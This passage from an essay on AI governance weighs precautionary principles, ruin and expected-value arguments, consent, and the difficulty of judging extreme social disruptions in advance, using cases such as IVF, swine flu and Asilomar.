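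For AI, a good reply to the objection is that losing the power to correct mistakes differs from losing one benefit. The cancer deaths are final, but the decision to hold the system back can still be reversed, because journalists can count the deaths, relatives can protest, and the next parliament can approve the system. If a regime that nobody can remove refuses the same treatment, just as many patients die, and the survivors can do nothing about the next refusal.

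The invented deployment case roughly illustrates the difference. People who can withdraw a bad system expect 64 from deploying it, while people who can neither withdraw it nor insist on waiting expect 25. The second group faces a similar shortfall with each later system, whereas a forgone benefit is counted only once.

Sunstein's own account partly supports this reply. He argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that they have lost something unique that money cannot replace. Self-government seems to be such a good. But he also warns that unique goods are not infinitely valuable, and people make trade-offs involving them all the time. A one-in-a-billion chance of lock-in would hardly justify letting 200,000 patients die. The reply also doesn't address the harm to those patients, who will be dead by the time parliament changes its mind.

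Prevention could also damage the power to correct mistakes. To enforce a ban worldwide, governments might create an authority with the power to search every data centre, and that authority could become as hard to remove as the regime it was supposed to prevent. MacAskill calls a version of this problem the "lock-in paradox": a society may have to fix some rules in place to avoid a worse lock-in. Sunstein makes a similar allowance for "precommitment value", because people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility in advance, for example by adopting a constitution. Most constitutions include a procedure for amending them, though, and a ban on an AI system could likewise expire unless an elected parliament renewed it. That would make a mistaken ban easier to correct, but it would also make it easier for a careless majority to drop a justified one.

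## Arguments for avoiding extreme disruptions outright

Almost everyone would avoid an extreme disruption if doing so required no sacrifice. People disagree about how much medicine, income or convenience a society should give up to make one less likely, and whether there is a point at which it should refuse to give up more. Those who want to avoid extreme disruptions "outright" can mean quite different things by that.

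### Three readings of "avoid outright"

On the strictest reading, nobody may do anything that makes an extreme disruption more likely, whatever the benefits. A weaker reading sets a strong presumption against such actions that only very large benefits can override. On the weakest reading, there is no special rule. People weigh harms and benefits as usual, and mostly avoid extreme disruptions because the losses would be so large.

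These readings lead to different conclusions when the risk is small. Suppose a new AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise saves 12,000 lives. Multiplying the loss by its probability gives 8,000 expected deaths, so ordinary weighing favours the system by about 4,000 lives. The absolute constraint forbids the system, even if it would otherwise save a billion people.

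A presumption's strength determines what it rules out, and *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) offers a way to measure that strength. Buchak argues that people may reasonably give worse outcomes more weight than their probability. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome. Here that turns 0.999999 into roughly 0.999998, so the disaster gets a weight of two in a million instead of one. The disaster now counts as 16,000 deaths, so this person rejects a system that saves 12,000 people but accepts one that saves 100,000.

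An absolute constraint makes most sense for deliberate acts. A government can refuse to set up a permanent dictatorship, just as it can refuse to torture prisoners. But it can't eliminate the chance that some research grant will one day help a dictator, so an absolute constraint on risks would forbid nearly everything. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) says the claim that no benefit could ever make up for an increase in catastrophic risk is too implausible to discuss seriously. He points out that most people happily support AI research even if they know about the warnings of its dangers, because they want safer roads and more accurate diagnoses.

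### Precaution

A precautionary principle calls for action against a danger before scientists have established that it is real. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Maximin is a much stricter rule, which requires choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why maximin is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose the result of one option will be worth either 7 or 6, and the result of another will be worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if the second has a 99% chance of a result worth 15.

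The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to special circumstances in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He adapts his conditions from John Rawls, who had used them in his theory of justice. Gardiner's argument is that people should choose the option with the best worst case when all of the following hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
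3. The options that caution rules out have unacceptable worst cases.
4. The threats are realistic, so that wild speculation does not count.

Gardiner gives the everyday example of a family that insures its house. The family pays a premium it can easily afford so that it doesn't have to fear a ruinous loss.

Permanent loss of human control over AI would clearly be unacceptable, and nobody has reliable probabilities for it. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic, but the condition about gains seems even harder to meet. If a government halts all advanced AI, the guaranteed minimum is a world without that AI's discoveries, which is unacceptable for a patient whose cancer it might have cured. The 200,000 patients who died waiting in the earlier example would almost certainly have cared about the gains. People in poor countries also have much to gain from economic growth, because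 higher incomes pay for clean water and vaccines. A general halt therefore fails the condition if AI would really deliver such benefits.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred, who also defends a maximin version of precaution, instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The condition then holds however much people want the cure. But this brings the principle close to an absolute constraint, and its supporters would have to explain why 200,000 deaths are not also such an outcome.

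A better reply is to propose a narrower precaution. A law that lets courts switch off automated police takes nothing away from cancer patients, so it can meet the condition even though a general halt cannot. Similarly, if researchers could find the cure with a specialised medical system, people would lose little by doing without a more dangerous general one. Whether they could is a factual question, and the answer may vary by disease.

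Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that Gardiner's principle helps much. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so agreement about that case doesn't show what to do in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the principle does not even capture people's intuitions about the easy cases, and favors a handful of separate practices from navigation instead.

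In harder cases, cautious rules can contradict each other. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case do some harm to animals that drink there. Maximin rules out adding it, because the worst result is a dead lake and sick animals as well. Another rule, minimax regret, is to minimise the largest possible gap between what people get and the best they could have got. This rule favours adding the iron acetate, because doing nothing might lose a lake that they could have saved. An AI system that might stop a pandemic, but might also make one worse, would present the same conflict.

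It is also unclear whether precaution should be based on not knowing the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better basis is risk-avoidance, which means giving more attention to worse scenarios even when people can assign them exact probabilities.

### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their case for precaution on the mathematics of gambling. A gambler who loses his entire fortune cannot return to the table, and they call an unrecoverable loss of this kind "ruin". They argue roughly as follows:

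1. Some actions carry a small chance of ruin for everyone, such as human extinction.
2. A society that accepts such a risk once, because it is small, has the same reason to accept it again.
3. If society keeps accepting risks of that size, ruin eventually becomes all but certain.
4. So society should not take such risks at all.

The risk of ruin grows with repetition because a single loss ends the series. A 1% risk each year leaves a 99% chance of surviving one year, but only a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving a century. Other gambles usually become safer when repeated. Buchak gives the example of a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing, which is risky once but almost certain to average about five dollars over a long series.

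The 37% figure assumes that the annual risk stays at 1%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never suffering ruin is about 98%. Even if it falls by only a twentieth each year, the chance is still about 82%. The risk from AI might fall in this way if most of the danger comes in the first years, while engineers are still learning to control a new kind of system.

The argument is also weaker if society can recover from the loss. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of falling under a dictatorship and, once it has, a 10% chance each year of getting rid of it. In the long run it would spend about one year in eleven under dictatorship. That would be a strong reason for better safeguards, but it would be ruin only if nobody could ever remove the dictatorship.

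In the argument's defence, the risk will not fall by itself, and each more capable generation of AI could raise it. A society that runs a constant 1% risk of ruin indefinitely will almost certainly be ruined eventually. However, this is a reason to reduce the risk within a limited time, which a society might do without a permanent ban.

Taleb and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no finite benefit can balance even a tiny chance of ruin. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. This would justify an absolute constraint, but it would also give a one-in-a-million chance of extinction the same expected harm as a 50% chance, leaving no reason to prefer the safer option. They partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations of a kind that the Earth has survived for billions of years. That exception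 covers neither a new AI system nor a worldwide ban on one, since both lack such a record.

Taleb and colleagues apply the argument only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis because an accident stays fairly local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the plants can spread uncontrollably. Supporters of these crops say they could relieve hunger, which Taleb and colleagues compare to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison assumes that the crops carry a real risk of ruin, which their supporters deny.

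The distinction between local and spreading harm suggests some fairly cheap precautions for AI. A faulty diagnostic system in one hospital harms that hospital's patients, but the same fault in a model shared by thousands of hospitals could harm patients at all of them at once. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop failures from spreading, and hospitals could create one by using several unrelated models.

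### Expected value

Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* argues for making the reduction of existential risk a priority, without treating any loss as infinite. Its premises are that the future could contain a vast number of people, that lives count equally no matter when they are lived, and that an existential catastrophe would destroy or permanently spoil that future. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10^16 future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

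If the one-in-a-million risk from the system that saves 12,000 people threatens 10^16 future lives, the expected loss is 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Ordinary weighing would then rule out the system, along with almost anything else that adds a detectable risk of extinction. In practice, the weakest reading of "avoid outright" becomes nearly as strict as the absolute constraint.

Critics object that this reasoning lets tiny chances of vast gains or losses dominate every decision. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile. Anyone who wants money to prevent extinction could use the same trick. Nobody can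 measure a change in risk of a millionth of a percentage point, or even tell whether a given policy raises or lowers the risk. For instance, banning an AI system might remove one danger but leave people without a defence against a future pandemic.

Many people who worry about AI reply that they do not think the probability is tiny. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so one can argue for expensive precautions without counting future generations or relying on tiny probabilities. Ord's figure is a personal judgement, though, and someone who puts the risk at one in a million has much less reason to support such precautions unless they also count future lives.

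The argument also covers only some extreme disruptions. Forty years of mass unemployment could meet the working test for "extreme", but if people later recovered, most of the 10^16 future lives would be unaffected. Preventing it might still be very valuable to the people who would live through it.

### Rights and consent

The arguments from ruin and expected value would not change if everybody affected had volunteered for the risk. An argument from rights depends on the fact that they have not:

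1. People have a right to certain things, such as a say in how they are governed, which nobody may take from them without their consent.
2. An extreme disruption would take such things from a great many people.
3. Most of these people never agreed to it, and those who are children or not yet born could not have agreed.
4. So nobody may bring the disruption about, even if other people would gain more than these people lose.

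Past technologies suggest that a strict requirement of consent would be far too demanding. Cars took over the streets without pedestrians' consent, and road crashes now kill more than a million people a year. If everyone affected by a technology had a veto, scribes could have blocked the printing press because it replaced their work.

The argument doesn't have to go that far, because it concerns only things people have a right to. Scribes had no right to be the only source of books, and slaveholders had no right to the people they lost through abolition. But pedestrians surely have a right to life, so cars, which kill some of them, remain a difficult case.

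A defender of the argument can also ask for less than individual consent. The Wingspread statement, which around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for an open, informed and democratic process that includes the people a decision might affect. Voters did not approve the car in advance, but they could later demand speed limits and seat belts, and some cities have closed streets to traffic. While people keep this power, their continued acceptance of a technology is an imperfect kind of consent. A change that permanently removed their political influence would also remove their ability to withdraw that consent.

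Future people cannot take part in any such process. Buchak proposes that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we should assume they would take a risk only if every reasonable person would. She concludes that the present generation should make large sacrifices to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

Too much caution can be unreasonable, so this rule does not give the most cautious person a veto. In Buchak's example, a student values success as a musician ten times as much as success as a lawyer. If she has a 98% chance of succeeding in music, choosing law would be unreasonable. A one-in-a-million risk from a very beneficial AI system might therefore be acceptable. But reasonable people could easily disagree about accepting a 1% chance of losing self-government in return for a cancer cure. The rule would then count against imposing that risk on future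 people. Patients who need the cure now could object that they did not consent to the delay either.

### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. For example, if regulators approve an AI tool that detects heart attacks, it may miss some that a doctor would have caught. If they refuse, or while they delay the decision, patients may die of heart attacks that only the tool would have detected.

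The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes the strong version of the precautionary principle as reversing the burden of proof and covering more than serious or irreversible threats. A principle limited to extreme outcomes would not apply to the heart attack tool. Taleb and colleagues make a similar reply to the objection that precaution would stop people from crossing the road. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic risks one life, and the mistake does not spread to the rest of humanity.

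This reply fails when acting and not acting could both lead to an extreme outcome, such as when banning a dangerous AI system requires a dangerously powerful enforcer. Steel explains why some other replies fail too. Regulators could ignore any danger with evidence below a fixed level, but the evidence for both dangers may be above it. They could also argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But imposing a regulation is itself an action, so they would be responsible for any harm it caused.

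Steel's own answer relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He makes this more precise with two requirements. "Consistency" means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. "Efficiency" means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet this first requirement.

Suppose a government adopts the version "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to permanent rule by a few, restrict it". It considers three ways to stop a small group from seizing power with automated police:

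- A world authority with unlimited powers of search might itself become permanent rule by a few. If there is some scientific evidence of this, the principle counts against the authority, which fails on consistency.
- A ban on all police software passes if there is no such evidence against it, but it would be expensive and would also remove harmless tools such as automatic transcription of interviews.
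- A law that lets courts switch off automated police also passes, and it costs much less. Efficiency therefore favours it, provided that it works about as well as the ban.

Steel's principle therefore does not forbid every option. In some cases, though, it cannot justify any precaution. Steel suggests that the principle might be unable to justify preemptive war, for example.

The weak point is the choice of which harms to count. The government in the example counted only permanent rule by a few. If it had counted any irreversible loss of life, a precaution that delayed a cancer cure would have failed the test of consistency. A government could protect almost any precaution from the objection by leaving out the harms it causes. To prevent this, the government needs a reason for its choice of harms that doesn't depend on which precaution it already prefers.

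### Peterson's inconsistency result

Peterson (2006) objects more formally in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He proves two theorems and argues that they show no version of the principle can satisfy the conditions any reasonable decision rule should.

One simple rule is to prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and to be indifferent between options that are equally likely to. A theorem in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) shows that this rule conflicts with the obvious idea that, other things being equal, the less likely a bad result is, the better. Suppose two medical AI systems carry the same small risk of catastrophe, but one has a high chance of curing a disease and the other has a low chance. The rule ranks them equally, although everybody should prefer the one more likely to cure the disease. Supporters of precaution can easily avoid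 this problem by dropping the part of the rule about equal risks and letting ordinary benefits decide those cases, and Stewart acknowledges that they might want to.

A milder rule, which requires choosing the less risky option only when the difference in risk is large enough to matter, is harder to defend. Suppose the rule ignores differences smaller than one percentage point, and a company releases four AI models in turn. Each model adds 0.3 points to the risk of catastrophe but brings enough benefit to make up for it. Each release then leaves society at least as well off as before, so society should be at least as well off after all four as it was before the first. But the total risk has risen by 1.2 points, so under the rule the original situation was better.

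These preferences are cyclical, so they violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefer X to Z. Stefánsson proves a general version of this result. He also considers a rule that accepts any risk of catastrophe below a fixed level. This rule avoids the cycle, but officials could no longer assess policies one at a time. They would have to jointly assess every policy they might ever adopt, which is not feasible.

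Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes several of Peterson's premises. He thinks that people often cannot compare the likelihoods involved, or compare the value of a catastrophe with that of ordinary goods. Stewart answers by proving versions of the theorems that hold even when some likelihoods and values can't be compared. A supporter of precaution therefore can't escape the theorems just by appealing to deep uncertainty about AI.

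Steel has a separate objection to Peterson's original proof, which assumed that some benefit could exactly balance an increased risk of catastrophe. Steel considers this assumption arbitrary when people have only rough categories such as "good" and "catastrophic". Stefánsson's version avoids the problem because it requires only that some benefit at least make up for the added risk. Stefánsson reports that Steel takes the results to show which standard principles of decision-making a supporter of precaution must reject.

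The results affect the three readings of "avoid outright" differently. They don't apply to people who accept an absolute constraint, because those people deny that any benefit can make up for added catastrophic risk, though that denial has its own problems. They also don't affect ordinary weighing, which never used the disputed rules. They do count against a strong presumption with a fixed trigger, but seemingly not against one that uses Buchak's method of giving extra weight to bad outcomes. That method gives each option a single score, so preferences cannot be circular, and a large enough benefit can still outweigh a risk.

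A government might still want a fixed trigger because it is easier to write into law. It could apply the trigger to the total risk added by all releases since a chosen date. The fourth model in the example would then set off the trigger, even though that model adds no more risk than the first.

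## Why extreme outcomes are hard to judge in advance

A government can add up the risk from successive AI models only if somebody can estimate that risk. Estimating it means predicting what a change would do to society and judging how bad the result would be. People can do one of these well and the other badly. In 1950, a good forecaster might have predicted that most married American women would have paid jobs by 2000, and then called this the ruin of the family. With leaded petrol, the mistake was in the prediction. Governments in the 1920s didn't think it acceptable to poison children, but they let refiners add lead to petrol because they didn't believe the scientists who predicted the harm.

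### Predicting what a technology will do

The Collingridge dilemma, from Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980), is that a technology's effects become clear only once it is hard to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his explanation that people don't act earlier because they know too little about the harms to justify acting.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new technology's effects are hard to know early on because the technology is still changing, and because its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build their social and economic life around it. For example, a company that tests an AI scheduling assistant on 200 employees will soon learn whether it double-books meeting rooms, but the trial can't show what happens to office careers when every employer uses one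 and stops hiring juniors. By the time that is clear, colleges may have closed their secretarial courses, and firms may have nobody left who can work without the software.

AI may leave less time than earlier technologies did between the point when its effects are still unknown and the point when it is hard to change. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that Google's founders needed around five years to bring their research on web search to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, new research on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. A company can now release a new AI model in a routine update to software that people already use, although Lazar expects some other uses of AI to spread more slowly.

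Collingridge thought it impossible to predict a technology's social effects early in its development, but that seems too strong. In June 1945, a month before the first test of an atomic bomb, the Franck Report correctly warned of a nuclear arms race, though the warning didn't prevent it.

Forecasts of AI progress differ by up to two decades. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050. For superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, that date was 2047. Part of the gap between Metaculus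 and the survey comes from definitions, since the institute set a demanding standard that AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) also reports that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to prepare for some capabilities earlier than the median expert expects. It is much weaker evidence about social effects, because a system can do well on tests long before many workplaces depend on it.

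A forecast of an extreme disruption usually depends on several steps going as expected. Suppose someone predicts that AI agents will become able to run a government department, that ministers will use them for this, that the officials who could replace them will leave, and that parliament will then be unable to take back control. If the forecaster is 80% confident of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, their confidence in the whole sequence should be 0.8^4, or about 41%. But the same outcome could happen in a way the forecaster never considered, so its overall probability could be higher than 41%.

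Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expected demand to grow and built more power stations just in case, and consumers then used more electricity because more was available. Governments might similarly subsidise data centres for AI because they expect every firm to need them. If the cheap computing leads firms to reorganise around AI, the forecast will look better than it was.

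Collingridge's remedy was to look for decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly. Genus and Stirling explain that he thought people could recognise an inflexible technology before they knew what harm it would do. Such technologies tend to take a long time to build, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital and need specialised infrastructure. He found these features in cases such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. His approach helps with the condition about corrective capacity in the working test of extremity. A parliament can see that a proposed system has no manual backup even if it doesn't know whether the system will ever fail. But a technology can be very inflexible, as sewers are, without being harmful.

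### Values that change with the technology

Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether an outcome is good or bad, because a technology can change the values people use to judge it. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call this technomoral change. Moral views influence which technologies people build and how they use them, and living with those technologies changes people's moral views.

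In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a good example of a technology whose effects were hard to judge in advance. Doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and transfer the embryo to the womb. Before the first IVF birth in 1978, some critics feared that the children would be unhealthy. Others thought IVF would threaten the family by separating parenthood from sex and pregnancy, or by turning children into products. More than ten million children have since been born through IVF, and many people now regard it as ordinary medicine, though the Catholic Church still opposes it.

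Some of the fears were factually wrong, since most IVF children turned out healthy and their parents loved them. Other predictions came true, but people came to mind the outcomes less. With a donated egg and a surrogate, a child can have one genetic mother, another woman who gives birth, and a third who raises the child. Clinics can also test embryos and choose which to transfer.

It isn't obvious whose judgement should count. People who grew up with IVF know much more about it than the critics of 1970 did, which is a reason to trust them. But IVF has also partly shaped their idea of a family. If a country had banned IVF in 1970, its citizens might now be just as confident that the ban was right.

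Even so, IVF would probably have passed the working test in 1970. A critic who found it deeply unnatural could still have struggled to name any large group of people who would lose their lives, liberty or livelihoods. Criteria based on such basic losses seem less exposed to changing values than criteria based on the natural family or human dignity, though people also change their minds about what liberty includes.

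Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, makes a more radical argument, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it means to follow a rule. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To say that a change is progress, people have to apply concepts such as "harm" or "death" to it correctly.
2. What counts as applying a concept correctly to a new kind of case depends on broad agreement in how a community judges.
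3. In a social disruption, this agreement breaks down.
4. So during a disruption there is no shared standard for deciding which response would be progress, and people often settle this only afterwards.

The surprising second premise is that how a concept applies to a new case depends on what the relevant community comes to accept. Lane argues that a rule could not settle the matter in advance, because this leads to an endless regress. When doctors first had to decide whether a patient on a ventilator was dead, they could have proposed a rule for applying the word to such patients. But they would have needed a further rule to show that they had interpreted the first one correctly, and so on. On Lane's view, brain death became the right answer because the relevant community accepted it. Lane says that a justification outside any community makes as little sense as its being five o'clock on the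 sun, a comparison borrowed from Wittgenstein. Lane concludes that people cannot "get ahead" of social disruption.

Disruption seems to remove only some of the standards we use to judge outcomes, so it should still be possible to judge some outcomes in advance. The ventilator made it unclear whether certain patients were alive, but nobody began to doubt that shooting a healthy person kills them. If an AI system designed a virus that killed a million people, our concept of death would still apply. An AI companion that imitates a dead husband is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether his widow is grieving, deceiving herself or continuing a relationship.

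Lane also accepts that a long record of agreement gives people good reason to expect further agreement but does not guarantee it. Judgements made in advance are therefore fallible, and they are more fallible the more a development would change people's basic concepts.

A harder problem is that, on Lane's account, later agreement determines what was right all along. The children whose AI tutors had put them off elections could then make abolishing elections count as progress just by agreeing on it. Lane could reply that justification takes place only where people demand reasons from each other and offer them. Lane doesn't say so, but this is a reason to be especially wary of changes that would stop people from arguing about them later.

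### The record of false alarms

If people often misjudge disruptions in advance, there should be many cases of governments preventing something harmless. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review of such cases, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The agency's earlier volume contained only cases in which people had ignored warnings of real harm. When its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms, no suitable ones emerged.

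Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases in health and the environment that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each case with the scientific evidence, starting with international expert panels, then national bodies, then individual studies. A case counted as genuine only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They classified the cases as follows:

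| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

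The other three genuine cases were a US requirement to put cancer warnings on saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in full force.

The swine flu case shows how a mistaken precaution can look reasonable at the time. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919, and one of them died. Several theories about flu cycles suggested a pandemic was due. President Ford decided to "gamble on the side of caution" and vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, which had affected 107 people and killed six by mid-December. The pandemic never came, and the programme cost over $100 million in direct spending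 and probably about as much again in lawsuits.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The programme's leaders rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long once people started falling ill. Two studies, one on six British volunteers and one on monkeys, had also suggested that the virus was mild. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew. They also say nobody could have known in 1977 that saccharin would cause bladder cancer in rats but not in people.

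Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. Their figures support a narrower claim, that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm without good evidence. Calculating how often precautions are mistaken would require a list of all precautions, including those nobody complained about, so four out of 88 should not be read as that rate.

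The definition also makes a false alarm hard to prove, because showing that something is harmless usually takes much longer than raising a suspicion. The 32 uncertain cases may include many more false alarms, or none. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Many food scientists, for instance, would dispute their listing of genetically modified organisms as uncertain and the flavouring MSG as a real risk.

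This record may not carry over to social change. Doctors could compare the rate of nerve disease in vaccinated and unvaccinated Americans, but nobody can run the same country with and without AI agents. People also agree that cancer is bad and will still agree after the studies are finished, which may not be true of a social change. With swine flu, one winter showed that the fear was mistaken, but if a government bans AI systems from running its departments, people may never find out what would have happened, so a mistaken ban could last indefinitely.

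A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Lazar argues that machine learning has caused less discrimination than readers of the early research might have feared, partly because that research led people to test for bias and avoid the worst systems. Someone who looked only at the results might decide that the researchers had exaggerated.

Some warnings about digital technology seem to have been exaggerated. Lazar mentions predictions that personalised feeds would inevitably trap people in "filter bubbles", that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets, and that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. He thinks the people who made these predictions moved too quickly from what a technology could do to what it would do. The last prediction may still deserve another look, because democracy's survival of the 2024 elections is weak evidence that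 it would withstand more persuasive systems.

Biologists had an easier time judging the risks of recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might spread disease or cancer. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Containment measures included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

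The fears behind the moratorium therefore look largely mistaken, but it lasted only about seven months. It worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and because researchers could study the danger inside them. The organisers also kept the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. AI developers can similarly test a model for dangerous skills on an isolated computer, but they can't run a laboratory test of whether voters would still trust the news after ten years of AI-written articles.

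### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate method produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that officials examine 1,000 possible changes that AI might cause, of which 20, or 2%, would really be extreme. Their method has a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches 80% of the extreme changes, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly clears 90% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they give the following result:

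| | Extreme | Not extreme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. If the government prevents all 114 changes, it avoids 16 disasters but loses 98 acceptable changes. Prevention is then worthwhile only if missing a disaster does more than 98/16, or about 6.1, times as much harm as a false alarm.

Some pairs of outcomes meet this threshold fairly easily. Permanent loss of self-government is surely more than six times as bad as going without a better invoicing system. The threshold is much harder to meet if many of the false alarms would deprive people of a cancer cure. It also rises if prevention often fails. If preventive measures have the same downsides but work only half the time, a miss has to be about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

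The 2% matters a great deal, and nobody knows the real figure. If only 0.2% of the changes were extreme, a miss would have to be about 62 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% were, the two would need to be nearly equally bad. The percentage also depends on which candidates people list. Adding hundreds of far-fetched scenarios would lower the share of extreme changes and make any given alarm less credible.

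In this example, reducing false alarms improves the share of alarms that are correct more than catching every extreme change does. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% brings that share to only 17%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% brings it to 62%, because false alarms fall from 98 to about 10.

Officials could also put the 114 flagged changes through a second check. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 13 extreme changes and 10 harmless ones would remain flagged, so 57% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, officials would miss about seven of the 20 extreme changes instead of four. To limit the harm from these extra misses, they could keep a light temporary restriction on every change flagged by the first check and ban only those flagged by both. The second check would add much less if both checks relied on panels of similar experts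 with similar assumptions, because the panels would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Ways to judge better

One way to account for changing values is to write technomoral scenarios, which describe how moral opinion might change along with a technology. Swierstra and his colleagues proposed the method and used a hypothetical pill against obesity as an example. The writer starts from current views about weight and responsibility, adds the pill, imagines the arguments it would provoke and works out how people might settle them. A scenario about AI companions might describe how people who now find such companionship sad could come to think it unkind to let anyone be lonely. It wouldn't show how probable that change is, and a vivid scenario may seem more likely than it should.

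Lazar limits scenarios to what he calls the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and society. Within that range, he recommends conditional claims about which dangers and opportunities would follow if agents gained a certain ability while today's firms and laws were still in place. He thinks even transformative AI may lie inside the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. But he defines transformative AI partly by its rapid and radical effects on nearly every sector of society. The longer those effects continue, the less useful it is to assume that today's institutions are still in place.

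Lazar also reports a criticism of anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems before they arise. For AI, this work has come to focus on the worst possible outcomes. Critics say this neglects current harms and gives no guidance for the much more likely futures in which society avoids catastrophe but still changes irreversibly. Lazar accepts that this narrow focus is a mistake but thinks researchers can easily widen it, and he doubts that attending to future risks has to mean neglecting present ones.

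The criticism partly applies to a search for extreme disruptions, which by design leaves out most of what AI will do. The invented screening example also suggests a more practical problem, which is that people who study only disasters can't know their method's specificity because they have no harmless cases on which to measure false alarms.

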